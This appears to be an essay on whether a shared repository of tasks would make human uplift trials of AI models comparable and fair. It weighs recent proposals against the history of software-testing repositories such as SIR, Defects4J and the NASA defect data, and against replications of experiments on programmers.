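# Would a shared task repository make human uplift trials of AI models comparable and fairer?

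## Human uplift trials and the proposal to share their tasks

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. Most are randomised controlled trials, the design medical researchers use to test drugs. Researchers choose at random who gets the model, so they can attribute a later difference between the groups to the model rather than to the people in them. AI developers and some governments run uplift trials chiefly because they fear misuse. A model's ability to answer hard exam questions about biology or computer security does not by itself show how much practical help it would give an untrained person trying to cause harm.

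Research teams mostly devise their own tasks, so results from different trials are hard to compare. One remedy would be a task repository, a maintained collection of tasks that several teams could use, along with the materials needed to run and score them. Software engineering researchers keep such collections for their own experiments. Whether one would make uplift trials more comparable, and fairer to the models being tested, depends on several claims that are easy to confuse with one another.

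The word "uplift" has no agreed meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for human uplift trials, collects the conflicting usages. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, have used the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK government's AI Security Institute associates uplift studies with harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used it for changes in a model's own performance, rather than a human's, from one version to the next. In trials, the relevant meaning is the difference or ratio in performance between the group with the model and the group without it, which can be zero or negative.

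### How a trial runs

The organisers first decide whose abilities matter, then recruit people who resemble that group. Would-be attackers do not volunteer, so students, professionals or domain experts usually take their place, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of researchers who run uplift trials. The organisers then randomly assign the recruits to a group with the model or a control group without it. The control group usually keeps ordinary internet access, because the trial measures what the model adds to what people could already find. Keeping AI from the control group is difficult now that search engines and office software include it, and some participants cheat. AI use by the control group is called control-group leakage.

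Everyone then attempts the same task. In misuse research this is nearly always a proxy task, a safer or simpler activity that stands in for the harmful one. Scorers mark the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them. Participants can hardly be blinded in the same way, because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations of it may change how they work. A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used a simple version of this design. Participants attempted a complex procedure common in biological research, one group with the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, the other with the internet alone. The pilot was too small to yield a statistically significant result.

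Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot helps people repair a broken spreadsheet of a village library's loans. It recruits 80 adults who rarely use spreadsheets and assigns 40 to use the chatbot and 40 to a control group without it. Everyone has an hour, and a repair succeeds if the totals match an answer the team set beforehand. In the control group 16 people succeed (40%), and in the chatbot group 24 do (60%). The uplift is 20 percentage points as a difference, or 60/40 = 1.5 as a risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it). Chance could account for a good part of this, since the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 41 points.

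Suppose a second team gives the same chatbot to similar people with a much harder spreadsheet, and two of 40 succeed without it (5%) and six of 40 with it (15%). The difference has halved, to 10 points, but the ratio has doubled, to 3. If the second team had tested a rival's chatbot instead, each developer could have claimed that its model was the more helpful, or the less helpful, by choosing whether to quote the difference or the ratio. Readers could not tell from the published figures how much of the gap between the trials came from the model and how much from the spreadsheet.

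Researchers sort the ways in which such a trial can mislead under the heading of validity. The terms come from a tradition in the social sciences, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* applies four of them to uplift trials:

- Construct validity is the extent to which a task and its score measure the ability they are meant to represent. If the team cares about bookkeeping and the spreadsheet tests only the correction of formulas, construct validity is weak.
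- Internal validity is the extent to which the trial supports the claim that the model caused the difference. Leakage into the control group damages it, and so does an update to the model halfway through.
- External validity is the extent to which the finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and models.
- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the numbers can bear the conclusion. With 40 people per group, the library trial cannot show much.

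A fifth principle in the guidelines is transparency and repeatability, which means that outsiders can see what the team did and repeat it. A shared task could directly help with this. It could either improve or weaken construct validity, because if the task is a poor proxy, every team that uses it inherits its faults.

### Why developers and governments run them

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which commit them to testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches a stated level. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists uplift studies among the tests that serve these commitments in biology, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model). OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual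 assistance" towards biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Commitments worded this way practically require a control group. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) quote both phrases in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* and complain that the companies' tasks, criteria and reports differ so much that nobody can compare the results.

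Governments have a similar interest. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which include help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks and with large-scale cyberattacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission, sets out the details. The drafting chairs explain in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that signing the code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by other suitable means, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

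The Code's main provisions on evaluation mention human uplift studies once, in a list of example methods alongside question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. A signatory must carry out evaluations that are at least state of the art and appropriate to the risk, but it need not run an uplift trial. If it runs one in a full risk assessment, the trial must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The signatory must also tell the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, what the tasks were, how it scored them and how the results compare with any applicable human baselines. It must also describe the elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that determine how much of a model's ability a user obtains.

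That list of requirements does not include construct validity. The Code's definition of external validity partly overlaps with it, since it concerns whether results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. But a provider could still technically meet the definitions with a well-run trial whose task may not measure what it is meant to.

In one of the Code's recitals (introductory clauses that set out reasons), signatories recognise the advantages of "sharing model evaluations methods and/or infrastructure", but the recital doesn't commit them to a common stock of tasks. The AI Office will eventually hold descriptions of many providers' tasks, but it will receive them in confidential reports on particular models. Providers publish only summaries of these reports, where necessary and with sensitive material removed. The Code does let a provider compare models to show that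 a new one is no riskier than an older one, but this comparison relies on scores from lightweight benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can put to a new model in an afternoon, whereas a human trial needs new people every time.

### Who has proposed common tasks

The fullest statement of the idea comes from the RAND-led interview study by Paskov and colleagues, who approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. All 16 had run or were running at least one uplift study of a language model. Two people coded each transcript for themes. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology or biological risk and the others in fields such as software, cybersecurity and medicine. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least two groups. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Nine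 had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but weaker evidence of what would help them. Fourteen of the 16 worked at American institutions and only one worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations to industry. The shortage of industry participants matters for a repository because AI companies hold many of the tasks that others would want to borrow.

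Several interviewees suggested shared benchmark tasks for each field, mainly to reduce costs. Writing a realistic task, testing it and deciding how to score it is expensive, and each team currently pays for all of it. A consortium could divide the work, and one interviewee expected "huge economies of scale". Interviewees also suggested ways to improve the tasks. One wanted specialists and decision-makers to judge a proxy task before the trial starts and record in advance what a given result would imply about the real world. Others wanted each step of a long task scored separately, so that a participant who gets most of the way scores higher than one who never began. Paskov and colleagues add that a library with tasks from many teams could cover more of the routes by which someone might cause harm. A single trial has to pick one route, and finding no uplift there does not rule it out on the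 others.

Paskov and colleagues list task libraries first among nine solutions and suggest that they might ease three of nine difficulties: weak measurement, poor documentation, and the interpretation of results across models and over time. The other six are the choice of control conditions, recruitment, participants' differing skill with AI, models that change during a study, leakage and spillover between groups, and the effect of expectations. Paskov and colleagues call this matching of solutions to difficulties illustrative and do not advocate any particular solution. Even so, it suggests that common tasks could do only so much to make trials comparable. For example, two teams could use the same spreadsheet task and still get incomparable results if only one of them recruited accountants.

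In the first version of the paper, published in March 2026, Paskov and colleagues warned in a footnote that teams may converge on what is easy to measure. The May 2026 revision unfortunately omits this warning, which is the most serious doubt anyone in this small literature has raised about sharing tasks. A convenient but unrepresentative task affects only one trial if one team picks it, but if ten teams take it from a repository, their results will agree and the agreement will look like confirmation. RAND's own summary of the March version, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, lists standardised task libraries among "emerging solutions". The interviews support a weaker claim, since practitioners proposed libraries but the study reports no trial of one.

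Vaccaro and colleagues, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, take a different route in their position paper, which bears a January 2026 date and appeared online that March. They reviewed nine public evaluations of harmful uplift and found that only one had released its data and that four gave no sample size. They recommend that every study include a condition in which the model attempts the task alone, besides people alone and people with the model. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the participants used the model well or simply passed on its answer. Their main measure is a ratio:

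U = performance with the model / performance without it

The spreadsheet example suggests that U depends on how difficult the task is. This weakens Vaccaro and colleagues' argument that U allows comparison between tasks and studies with quite different scores because it has no units. When four people in five succeed without help, the ratio of success rates cannot exceed 1.25, however good the model is. On a task that one person in 20 can do without help, the ratio can reach 20. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a flag for a wholly new capability. In a small trial, one lucky control participant would remove that flag.

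Their proposal for tasks addresses a different gap, between a safe proxy and the dangerous activity it represents. They would describe every task along a set of dimensions, including complexity, required expertise, time horizon and fields of knowledge. In their detailed version, each task becomes a list of 18 numbers, and a weighted formula calculates how similar two tasks are. Researchers would first show that performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and only then extend the findings to less similar ones. The taxonomy and similarity scores would be public, so that researchers could see how a new proxy relates to existing tasks.

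The scheme is attractive because it would let teams relate results from different tasks without all using the same one, but it is far from working. In the formula as printed, doubling every weight halves the similarity of any two tasks, so two teams' scores agree only if both fix the weights on the same scale. The standards for accepting a proxy are low and inconsistent. In the main text, a proxy must account for a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target is enough, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. Calculating that correlation also requires measuring uplift on the target tasks, and proxies exist because researchers often cannot do so safely. Vaccaro and colleagues present the scheme as an example for others to refine.

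They look to the national AI safety institutes for infrastructure. The institutes would accept preregistrations (a team's plans, lodged before it collects data) in access-controlled repositories, arrange independent review of the methods, keep secure registries of results and pool data across developers. They would also run shared models that forecast a new AI system's uplift from its benchmark scores. These repositories would hold plans and results, and sharing tasks for other teams to reuse would be a further step. The forecasting scheme seems to need that step, because a forecast trained on uplift figures from unrelated tasks would have trouble separating better models from easier tasks.

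Other work on method does not propose a shared repository of uplift tasks modelled on those that software engineering researchers built. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers advice on designing, running and documenting uplift studies. The 2026 guidelines on randomised trials draw on software engineering for its community standards on how to conduct experiments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists briefs and reports up to July 2026, and none of the titles concerns shared uplift tasks, though titles are weak evidence of what companies discuss in private. The literature therefore offers no ready-made defence of the analogy, and the case for it has to be assembled from separate sources.

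### The case in six premises

Set out in full, the argument for a shared repository needs the following.

1. Differences between tasks are a main reason why the results of uplift trials cannot be compared. Vaccaro and colleagues name varying tasks first among the causes, but they also name varying criteria and reporting, and the interview study adds people, controls and changing models.
2. Common tasks with good descriptions would remove that obstacle. The descriptions are metadata, structured information about a task such as its difficulty, time limit, scoring rule, version and past use. This premise assumes that teams would choose the same tasks and run them in the same way.
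3. Common tasks would leave less room to favour a model. The fear is cherry-picking, the choice of tasks, outcomes or comparisons because they give the result one wants. The two 2026 proposals rest on cost, comparability and validity, so fairness between models is an additional claim.
4. Tasks keep their value when teams reuse them. They lose it through contamination, the leak of test tasks or their answers into a model's training or tuning.
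5. Trials can be large enough to tell models apart. A median of 110 participants means about 55 in each of two groups. Paskov and colleagues left statistical conclusion validity out of their analysis, because the practitioners' difficulties lay elsewhere, and so the interviews give this premise no support.
6. Teams can share tasks despite hazard and secrecy. The tasks of most interest to governments are the ones whose owners have most reason to keep them private.

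A shared repository could be useful even if some of the six premises fail. If trials stay too small to rank models, it could still spare each team the expense of inventing tasks, which is all that the economies-of-scale argument promises. If hazardous tasks stay restricted, a collection of harmless ones might still serve research on productivity or education. But all six premises must hold for a repository to let a regulator compare two developers' uplift results and trust that neither had picked the easier test.

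## How software testing researchers built a shared repository

Software testing researchers run experiments to compare methods for finding faults in programs. By the early 2000s, they had much the same problem that uplift researchers have now. Most teams used their own programs and their own sets of faults, so nobody could tell whether one method was better than another or had just been tested on easier material. One response was the Software-artifact Infrastructure Repository (SIR), which dates from 2004. In this field, an artefact is any object that researchers use in an experiment, such as a program, its tests or its known faults.

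### The Siemens programs

The repository grew out of researchers' habit of borrowing each other's programs for experiments. In *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria* (1994), Hutchins, Foster and colleagues studied whether tests that exercise more of a program's code also find more of its faults. They worked at Siemens Corporate Research in New Jersey and used seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. Ten people, mostly unaware of each other's work, planted faults in the programs, usually by changing a single line. The team would have preferred real faults from commercial software but had little information about any.

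Hutchins and colleagues then discarded more than half of the faults they had planted. Each program had between 1,067 and 5,548 test cases, and they kept a fault only if between 3 and 350 of those tests detected it. This rule removed more than 113 faults as too easy and more than 55 as too hard, which left 130. The rule suited a comparison of testing methods, because a fault that almost every test catches, or that none does, cannot show a difference between two methods. They warned that their faults might not be representative of those found in practice.

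Other researchers used the programs anyway, since material with ready-made tests and faults was scarce. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, cite a count of 17 high-profile papers in ten years that used the Siemens programs, a larger program called Space from the European Space Agency, or both. Researchers also changed the material. The 1994 paper lists 130 faults, but the copy that Andrews and colleagues used had 132, and the number of test cases had changed for all seven programs. Two teams could therefore both report results on "the Siemens programs" but have used different faults and test cases.

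### From borrowing to a repository

Experiments of any kind were still uncommon. Orso and Rothermel (2014), in *Software Testing*, cite a survey of two leading journals and four conferences from 1994 to 2003. Of the 224 testing papers it found, 107 reported an empirical study and only 37 a controlled experiment. Most of the studies used material that other researchers could not obtain. Most of the controlled experiments on public material used the Siemens programs.

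Hyunsook Do, Sebastian Elbaum and Gregg Rothermel, who were building SIR, described the underlying problems in 2004 and 2005. The most obvious was the work of preparing materials for an experiment. An experimenter needs a program of realistic but manageable size, often in several versions, with thorough tests and known faults. Free software seldom came with all of this, and companies seldom shared their software. The Siemens team had needed several people to study each program, and it aimed to test every reachable part of the code with at least 30 different test cases.

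Experiments were also hard to replicate. A second team needed the original programs and faults, and it could not recreate hand-planted faults from a description because they depended on the judgement of whoever had planted them. It was also hard to combine results from separate experiments, because a difference between two methods' results might come from the programs used to test them, as with the two spreadsheet trials.

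The US National Science Foundation funded the repository through a series of grants. The plan for an early grant, listed in the grant database Grantome, was to provide researchers and teachers in general with C and Java programs that had multiple versions, faults, test cases and specifications. A later grant of $272,000, which ran from 2010 to 2014, helped extend the collection to other kinds of software.

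### Inside an entry

*Running SIR Programs to Collect Fault-revealing and Coverage Data* (2018), a researcher's how-to note, takes as its example the entry for make, a standard tool that controls how other programs are compiled and built. Suppose one team has published a method for choosing which tests to rerun after a program changes, and a second team thinks it has a better one. An entry of this kind lets the second team hold most of the experiment constant:

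- The program fixes the size and complexity of the code that both methods have to deal with.
- Successive versions fix the changes between one release and the next. Without them, one team might try its method on a small correction and the other on a major rewrite.
- The test suites fix the stock of tests from which both methods choose. A method that discards tests will look better if the stock contains many redundant ones.
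- The faults fix what counts as success. A test detects a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from the correct one.
- Scripts run the tests and collect the results, so both teams follow the same procedure.
- Documentation explains where the artefacts came from and how to use them, which the second team would otherwise have to guess.
- The standard layout puts the same kind of file in the same place in every entry. A team that has automated its experiment on make can move to another program with little extra work.

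Programs stored in a repository can stop working as computers change. By 2018, according to the how-to note, researchers had reported that SIR's programs were too old to compile and run correctly, and the note's author used copies that another team had reorganised. Tasks for people would also become outdated as office software changes and AI tools make once-difficult work routine. Someone would need to keep maintaining the collection after the first grant ends.

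### Use and influence

Orso and Rothermel report that by February 2014, more than 2,100 people from over 600 companies and institutions had registered with SIR, and more than 580 papers had used its artefacts. The final report on the 2010–2014 grant, also on Grantome, gives 2,103 users but only 336 articles, conference papers and dissertations that cite SIR as a source of support. Neither source explains its counting method, and both sets of figures come from people who ran the repository. A stricter method is to read every paper that cites a data set and separate those that use the data from those that only mention it, as *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) did for data sets from a software engineering conference.

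Even the lower figure means that SIR met a real demand, but it is harder to establish that it improved the research. According to the final report, SIR made possible some studies that had previously been more difficult. That is plausible, but it is mostly a matter of convenience. Orso and Rothermel write that over the preceding decade, conferences and journals had come close to requiring some empirical evidence in every testing paper. They give SIR part of the credit, along with other repositories, open-source programs that came with their own tests, better tools for generating faults and wider knowledge of how to run experiments. Their account does not isolate SIR's effect. Stronger evidence would be a list of findings that second teams had confirmed, overturned or pooled because they had the same artefacts, but neither source provides one.

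Orso and Rothermel, one of whom co-founded SIR, also thought that researchers had relied on the old material for too long, and urged them to move on from the Siemens set. By 2014 the repository contained programs in four languages, but the two still saw too many studies of small and arguably unrepresentative programs. Evidently, offering a varied collection does not ensure that researchers will use its full range. They may keep choosing the entries that earlier papers used, partly because that makes their results comparable.

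A shared measure of success can mislead in a similar way. For years, researchers judged methods for locating faults by how far they narrowed down the suspicious lines of code. Orso and Rothermel recount that when somebody checked whether this helped engineers find the fault, the results cast doubt on both the methods and the measure. Scores on proxy tasks could also mislead researchers in this way.

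### Planted faults and real ones

SIR's main weakness was that most of its faults were artificial. People had planted some by hand, and software had generated others by mutation. Mutation makes small mechanical changes to the code, such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another or deleting a statement. Each altered copy of the program is called a mutant.

Andrews and colleagues tested whether hand-planted faults or mutants resemble real faults. They used the seven Siemens programs, which had hand-planted faults, and Space, which had 38 real faults that people had found while developing, testing or using it. They generated mutants of all eight programs, drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases for each program, and recorded the share of faults and the share of mutants that each set detected.

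In Space, the average test set caught 77% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants. In the Siemens programs, its detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for planted faults than for mutants. On average, 14% of the individual test cases for Space detected a given real fault, but only 3.5% of those for the Siemens programs detected a given planted one. Mutants therefore looked like a reasonable substitute for real faults, while the planted faults, which ten people had tried to make realistic, looked too hard to detect.

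Andrews and colleagues cite the 1994 selection rule as evidence for this conclusion, and a simple calculation supports them. In five of the seven Siemens programs, a fault detected by 14% of the test cases would have exceeded the limit of 350 test cases, so the original team would have discarded it. Anyone who later used the programs to estimate how many faults a testing method finds would have got too low a figure. They could also have misjudged whether a method was worth its cost, since an expensive method might beat a cheap one on the difficult Siemens faults but not be worth the money for the faults that programmers usually make.

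Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that some of the contrast could be due to the program, because only Space had real faults and it is more than ten times as long as any of the Siemens programs. Even so, a filter that suited one comparison in 1994 had ended up in studies with different aims. The same could easily happen in an uplift repository. A team might pick a task because about half of untrained people can do it, which leaves room for a model to help or to hinder. That task may be excellent for detecting a difference between two groups, but it would mislead a later team that used it to judge how much a model helps with a much harder activity.

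One response was to collect real faults. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014), in *Defects4J*, observe that researchers seldom used real bugs because extracting and reproducing them is difficult. Their database supplies bugs from Java programs that have already been extracted and can be reproduced. An early version had 357 bugs from five open-source programs, each with the faulty code, the corrected code and at least one test that fails on the first and passes on the second. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), an early outside study, says the database was suitable for evaluating bug-repair software because its bugs were real, came from large applications and had tests that encode how the program should behave.

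Defects4J is also selective, accepting only bugs that someone has noticed and fixed and that a test exposes, so it omits those that nobody has found or can reliably reproduce. Its five open-source Java programs don't represent software in general, and heavy reuse later raised the worry that repair tools were overfitting to its bugs. Still, its rule is easier to defend than the Siemens rule because every bug actually occurred. Uplift researchers could do the same in ordinary fields such as office work or programming by taking tasks from real jobs. In research on weapons they mostly have to invent a proxy, and every team that borrows it from a repository also adopts its writer's view of what the danger looks like.

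### The NASA defect data

Shared material can also be wrong. In the early 2000s NASA, the US space agency, published a set of tables about its software. Each row gives measurements of one module (a self-contained piece of code), such as its number of lines, and records whether it had a defect. Researchers used the tables to train and compare classifiers, programs that predict which modules are likely to be defective, so the tables served the same purpose as a shared task, although they are data. Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012) note in *Data Quality* that more than a quarter of 208 published studies of defect prediction had used the tables by the end of 2010.

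The first systematic warning came only in 2011, when Gray, Bowes and colleagues published *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets*. They cleaned 13 of the tables and had to remove between 6% and 90% of the recorded values in each. Shepperd and colleagues then found that most tables were circulating in two versions, one from NASA's own site and one from a public repository called PROMISE, and that no pair matched exactly. Some modules were recorded as having 1.1 lines of code. At least two tables had an impossible value of this kind in the first row, but hardly any users had mentioned it.

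Duplicates were another problem. In the largest table, 15,730 of the 17,186 rows counted as duplicates, so a classifier could be tested on rows from its training data and appear more accurate than it was. Shepperd and colleagues think duplicates are legitimate for some purposes. But researchers rarely explained in their papers how they had dealt with any of these problems, a criticism that Shepperd and colleagues also applied to themselves. They emailed the researchers behind five articles in the field's leading journal to find out which version of the data each had used. They suggested that repositories give every data set a traffic-light rating, based on its documentation and on whether others could reproduce results from it.

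Their own cleaned version still contained errors. In *The Jinx on the NASA Software Defect Data Sets* (2016), Petrić, Bowes and colleagues checked whether the lines of code, comments and blanks in each module added up to its total number of lines. In four of the 11 tables they examined, more than 60% of the rows were off by more than one line. After they removed the bad rows, two tables contained no defective modules and were useless for predicting defects. Nobody could trace the errors to their origin because NASA had not released the underlying code.

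The errors may have changed an important conclusion. Petrić and colleagues recount that a large benchmark study on the original tables found no significant difference between the best 17 classifiers, so the choice among them seemed unimportant. A similar study on cleaned tables found that the classifiers differed significantly. The two studies were not identical, so the cleaning may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a faulty task in a shared repository could plausibly make a better AI model and a worse one look alike in every trial that used it.

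Sharing helped expose the mistakes because several groups could examine the same tables. A private data set of the same quality might never have been checked. By the time of the 2016 study, however, the cleaned tables had disappeared from their original site, and Petrić and colleagues used copies from another repository that may have differed from the originals. Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2018), in *NASA MDP Software Defects Data Sets*, later moved the cleaned tables to the public archive Figshare. A researcher can rerun an old classifier on corrected data. An uplift team that finds a mistake in its scoring rule could likewise rescore the work it has kept, but if the task itself was faulty, it would have to repeat the trial with new participants.

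## Sharing materials for software experiments on people

SIR supported experiments in which a researcher runs a testing method on a program. The program stays the same between runs, so the researcher can repeat the experiment with a single setting changed. In *Promoting open science in test-driven software experiments*, Kessel and Atkinson (2024) replicated a well-known evaluation of AI tools that write code, ran it again with a different design and then reused the data for new questions, all without recruiting anyone.

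SIR is an imperfect model for uplift trials because they study people. One difficulty is that people vary widely in skill. *Building Knowledge through Families of Experiments* (Basili, Shull and Lanubile, 1999) cites measurements in which strong programmers outperformed weak ones by a factor of four to 25. No method in software engineering has an effect that large, so differences between participants can easily hide a real improvement.

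People also learn. Someone who has already searched a program for faults cannot come to it fresh a second time. Basili and a colleague, Selby, got around this in an experiment on three ways of finding faults, whose design appears in *Building Knowledge through Families of Software Studies*, an earlier version of the 1999 paper:

| | Day 1, program 1 | Day 2, program 2 | Day 3, program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
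| Group 1 | Code reading | Structural testing | Functional testing |
| Group 2 | Functional testing | Code reading | Structural testing |
| Group 3 | Structural testing | Functional testing | Code reading |

Every participant used all three methods, each on a different program. All three methods were in use each day, so practice could not favour one of them. The design worked because each method required its own documents, which the experimenters could withhold until the day they were needed.

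Having some people use the new method first doesn't work if they can't forget it afterwards. In a later experiment, Basili and his colleagues wanted to compare a detailed reading procedure with reviewers' usual habits, but they did not think they could teach the procedure and then ask people to forget it. Everyone therefore used their usual method on the first day and the new one on the second, so the effects of practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the procedure. An uplift trial that gave people the model and then took it away would have the same problem, since they would keep whatever they had learned from it.

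Meyer, Gall and colleagues wrote in *Empirical Answers to Fundamental Software Engineering Problems* (2013) that most of the uncontested successes of empirical software engineering have come from studies of code. If a result about code looks doubtful, other researchers can often check it on the same material. When two studies examine people and working practices, it is much harder to know what else differed between them.

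### Typical experiments on programmers

Software researchers have nevertheless run many experiments on people. In *A Survey of Controlled Experiments in Software Engineering* (2005), Sjøberg, Hannay and colleagues searched 5,453 articles published from 1993 to 2002 in 12 leading journals and conferences. They found 113 controlled experiments in which individuals or teams carried out software engineering tasks. Of the 5,488 participants, 87% were students and 9% were professionals. The average experiment had 49 participants, and the largest had 266.

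The most common task, used in a third of the experiments, was inspection, which means reading a document or piece of code to find defects. In others, people wrote programs, changed existing ones or answered questions about how a system worked. The tasks were short, with a median of one hour among the 41 experiments that had accurate times for each participant. Three-quarters of the experiments used software from student projects or software the researchers had built for the purpose. Uplift teams today also mostly make their own material.

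Only 20 of the 113 experiments were replications. Sjøberg and colleagues, like most of the researchers discussed here, use "replication" for both exact repetitions and studies that deliberately change something.

### The laboratory package

For experiments on people, the closest counterpart to an SIR entry is the laboratory package, a set of materials and instructions that one team gives another so it can repeat an experiment. As Basili and colleagues describe it, a package contains the experimental design, the documents participants work on, the procedures they follow and the methods of analysis. It also records why the original team made its main decisions.

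The reasons for design choices matter because teams replicate experiments for different purposes. A team that only wants to check whether a result is repeatable can copy the materials and procedures. A team that wants to correct a weakness in the design needs to know which weaknesses the original researchers accepted and what they gained by accepting them. A team that wants to try the experiment on different people or with a different measure of success has to work out which features it can safely change. For example, the researchers might have set a one-hour time limit because the task takes an hour in real work, or because they only had the room for an hour.

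Packages were part of a plan by Basili and colleagues for researchers to run families of experiments, series of related studies that vary known features so that the results can be combined. As a warning, they describe a 1976 study in which Basili and Reiter compared disciplined programming teams with looser ones. It was rigorous, but nobody replicated it, so nobody learned whether the findings held for more experienced developers or for teams organised differently. A family can also make up for flaws that no single study can avoid, because if several experiments with different weaknesses all find the same effect, those weaknesses are less likely to explain it.

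Five years before SIR, the 1999 paper also called for repositories of reusable materials, partly to save money. Basili and colleagues expected a greater benefit from experience with the materials, because each time a team used a document, researchers would learn more about how it worked in practice and could improve it.

A good package can help another team. In *Evaluación del Uso de un Paquete de Laboratorio en una Replicación Experimental*, Solari, Apa and Vegas tested a structured package in a replication, and it scored highly for completeness and usability. But a team can find a package easy to use and still get a different result from the original experiment.

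### Replications of perspective-based reading

One family of experiments tested perspective-based reading, a way of inspecting requirements documents, which set out what a planned program must do. Each reviewer reads the document as a designer, tester or user of the program would, following a procedure written for that role. Together the three should cover the whole document, though no single reviewer is responsible for every defect.

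The first experiment used professional developers from a NASA software group. Basili and colleagues estimated that each would cost at least $500 a day and that no more than 18 might be available, so they had everyone use both their usual review method and the new procedure. One group reviewed document A with their usual method on the first day and document B with the new procedure on the second. The other group reviewed the documents in the opposite order. The score was the number of faults reviewers found.

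The procedure helped developers with documents from outside their field but not with the kind they handled every day. *Building Knowledge through Families of Software Studies* reports that, in interviews afterwards, the developers gave the impression that they had gone back to their own techniques when the document was familiar. A time limit probably made this more tempting.

Other researchers then repeated the experiment with changes. The original had only simulated teams, by combining the faults that individuals found. Researchers at Kaiserslautern in Germany checked the simulation by having reviewers meet and agree on a list of faults. A group in Trondheim, Norway, kept a very similar design but altered the procedure to study whether reviewers followed it. The Trondheim group did not find the expected effects.

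In response to the Norwegian result, the Maryland researchers rewrote the procedure in much more detail and collected the reviewers' intermediate work, which showed how closely the reviewers had followed the procedure. The extra guidance confused beginners, whom the researchers had expected it to help, and got in the way of the most experienced reviewers. Only reviewers with moderate experience benefited. By 1999, groups in Italy, Brazil, Sweden and the United States had replicated the new version or were doing so. In a later experiment, He and Carver found perspective-based reading significantly more effective than a checklist, which supported the original study.

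Researchers learned a good deal from this family of experiments about when the procedure helps. It is poor evidence on whether identical materials give identical results, because most of the teams deliberately changed something.

### Replications of defect-based reading

A related method, defect-based reading, gives each reviewer a procedure for finding a particular class of fault. In the first experiment on it, 48 graduate students in computer science inspected requirements written in a formal notation. The experiment compared defect-based reading with using a checklist or no set method. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* describes this experiment and Porter and Votta's replication of it with professionals.

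This design had a proper control group, which worked without the new method on both days. A second group used the method on both days, and a third switched to it on the second day. If the control group had also improved on the second day, the researchers could have attributed that to practice or an easier document. However, the design required more people, and the control group learned nothing new, which is awkward when participants are students who expect to be taught.

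The original experiment compared three ways of inspecting requirements, and the new method did better. The researchers compiled extensive notes on how they had run the experiment, which groups in several countries used to replicate it. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) compared the same three methods and found no evidence that the new one was better.

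By 1999, Basili and colleagues had counted replications in five settings, with undergraduates, graduate students or practitioners as participants. The results differed, and they proposed that participants' experience explained the differences. Undergraduates may have lacked the modelling skills the method requires, and practitioners may have returned to techniques they already knew. Graduate students had the skills but not the ingrained habits. The hypothesis is sensible, but the part about practitioners rests on a single replication.

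### How often replications agreed

The survey by Sjøberg and colleagues gives a broader picture. They separated close replications, which kept most of the original conditions, from those that varied something essential, such as the participants, the software or the tasks:

| | Run by the original researchers | Run by other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Close replications | 3 of 3 confirmed the original | 2 of 2 confirmed the original |
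| Replications with an essential change | 7 of 8 confirmed it; 1 differed in part | 6 of 7 differed; 1 confirmed it in part |

Experiments on people can replicate. All five close replications agreed with the original, although five is a small number. When something essential changed, agreement depended heavily on who ran the study.

There are several possible reasons. Outside teams may have made bigger changes. The original researchers may have known things about running the experiment they had not written down. They also had a stake in the first result. Giancarlo Succi, a contributor to the 2013 panel, complained that the field typically publishes only confirmed hypotheses. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it does not record which outside teams had a laboratory package. Some teams used different tasks or software, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when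 the materials are the same.

The pattern is still discouraging for uplift trials. If two developers test their own models on a shared task, the trials will have different organisers, different participants and, by design, different models. This is much nearer to the bottom right of the table than to a close replication.

### What packages leave out

Researchers call the unwritten part of running an experiment tacit knowledge. In the early 2000s, Shull and American and Brazilian colleagues argued that experimental know-how is hard to pass on even with a well-specified package. Oliveira, Martimiano and colleagues (2004), including Shull and Basili, compared two Brazilian replications of perspective-based reading and looked at the participants' background and motivation as well as the defects they found.

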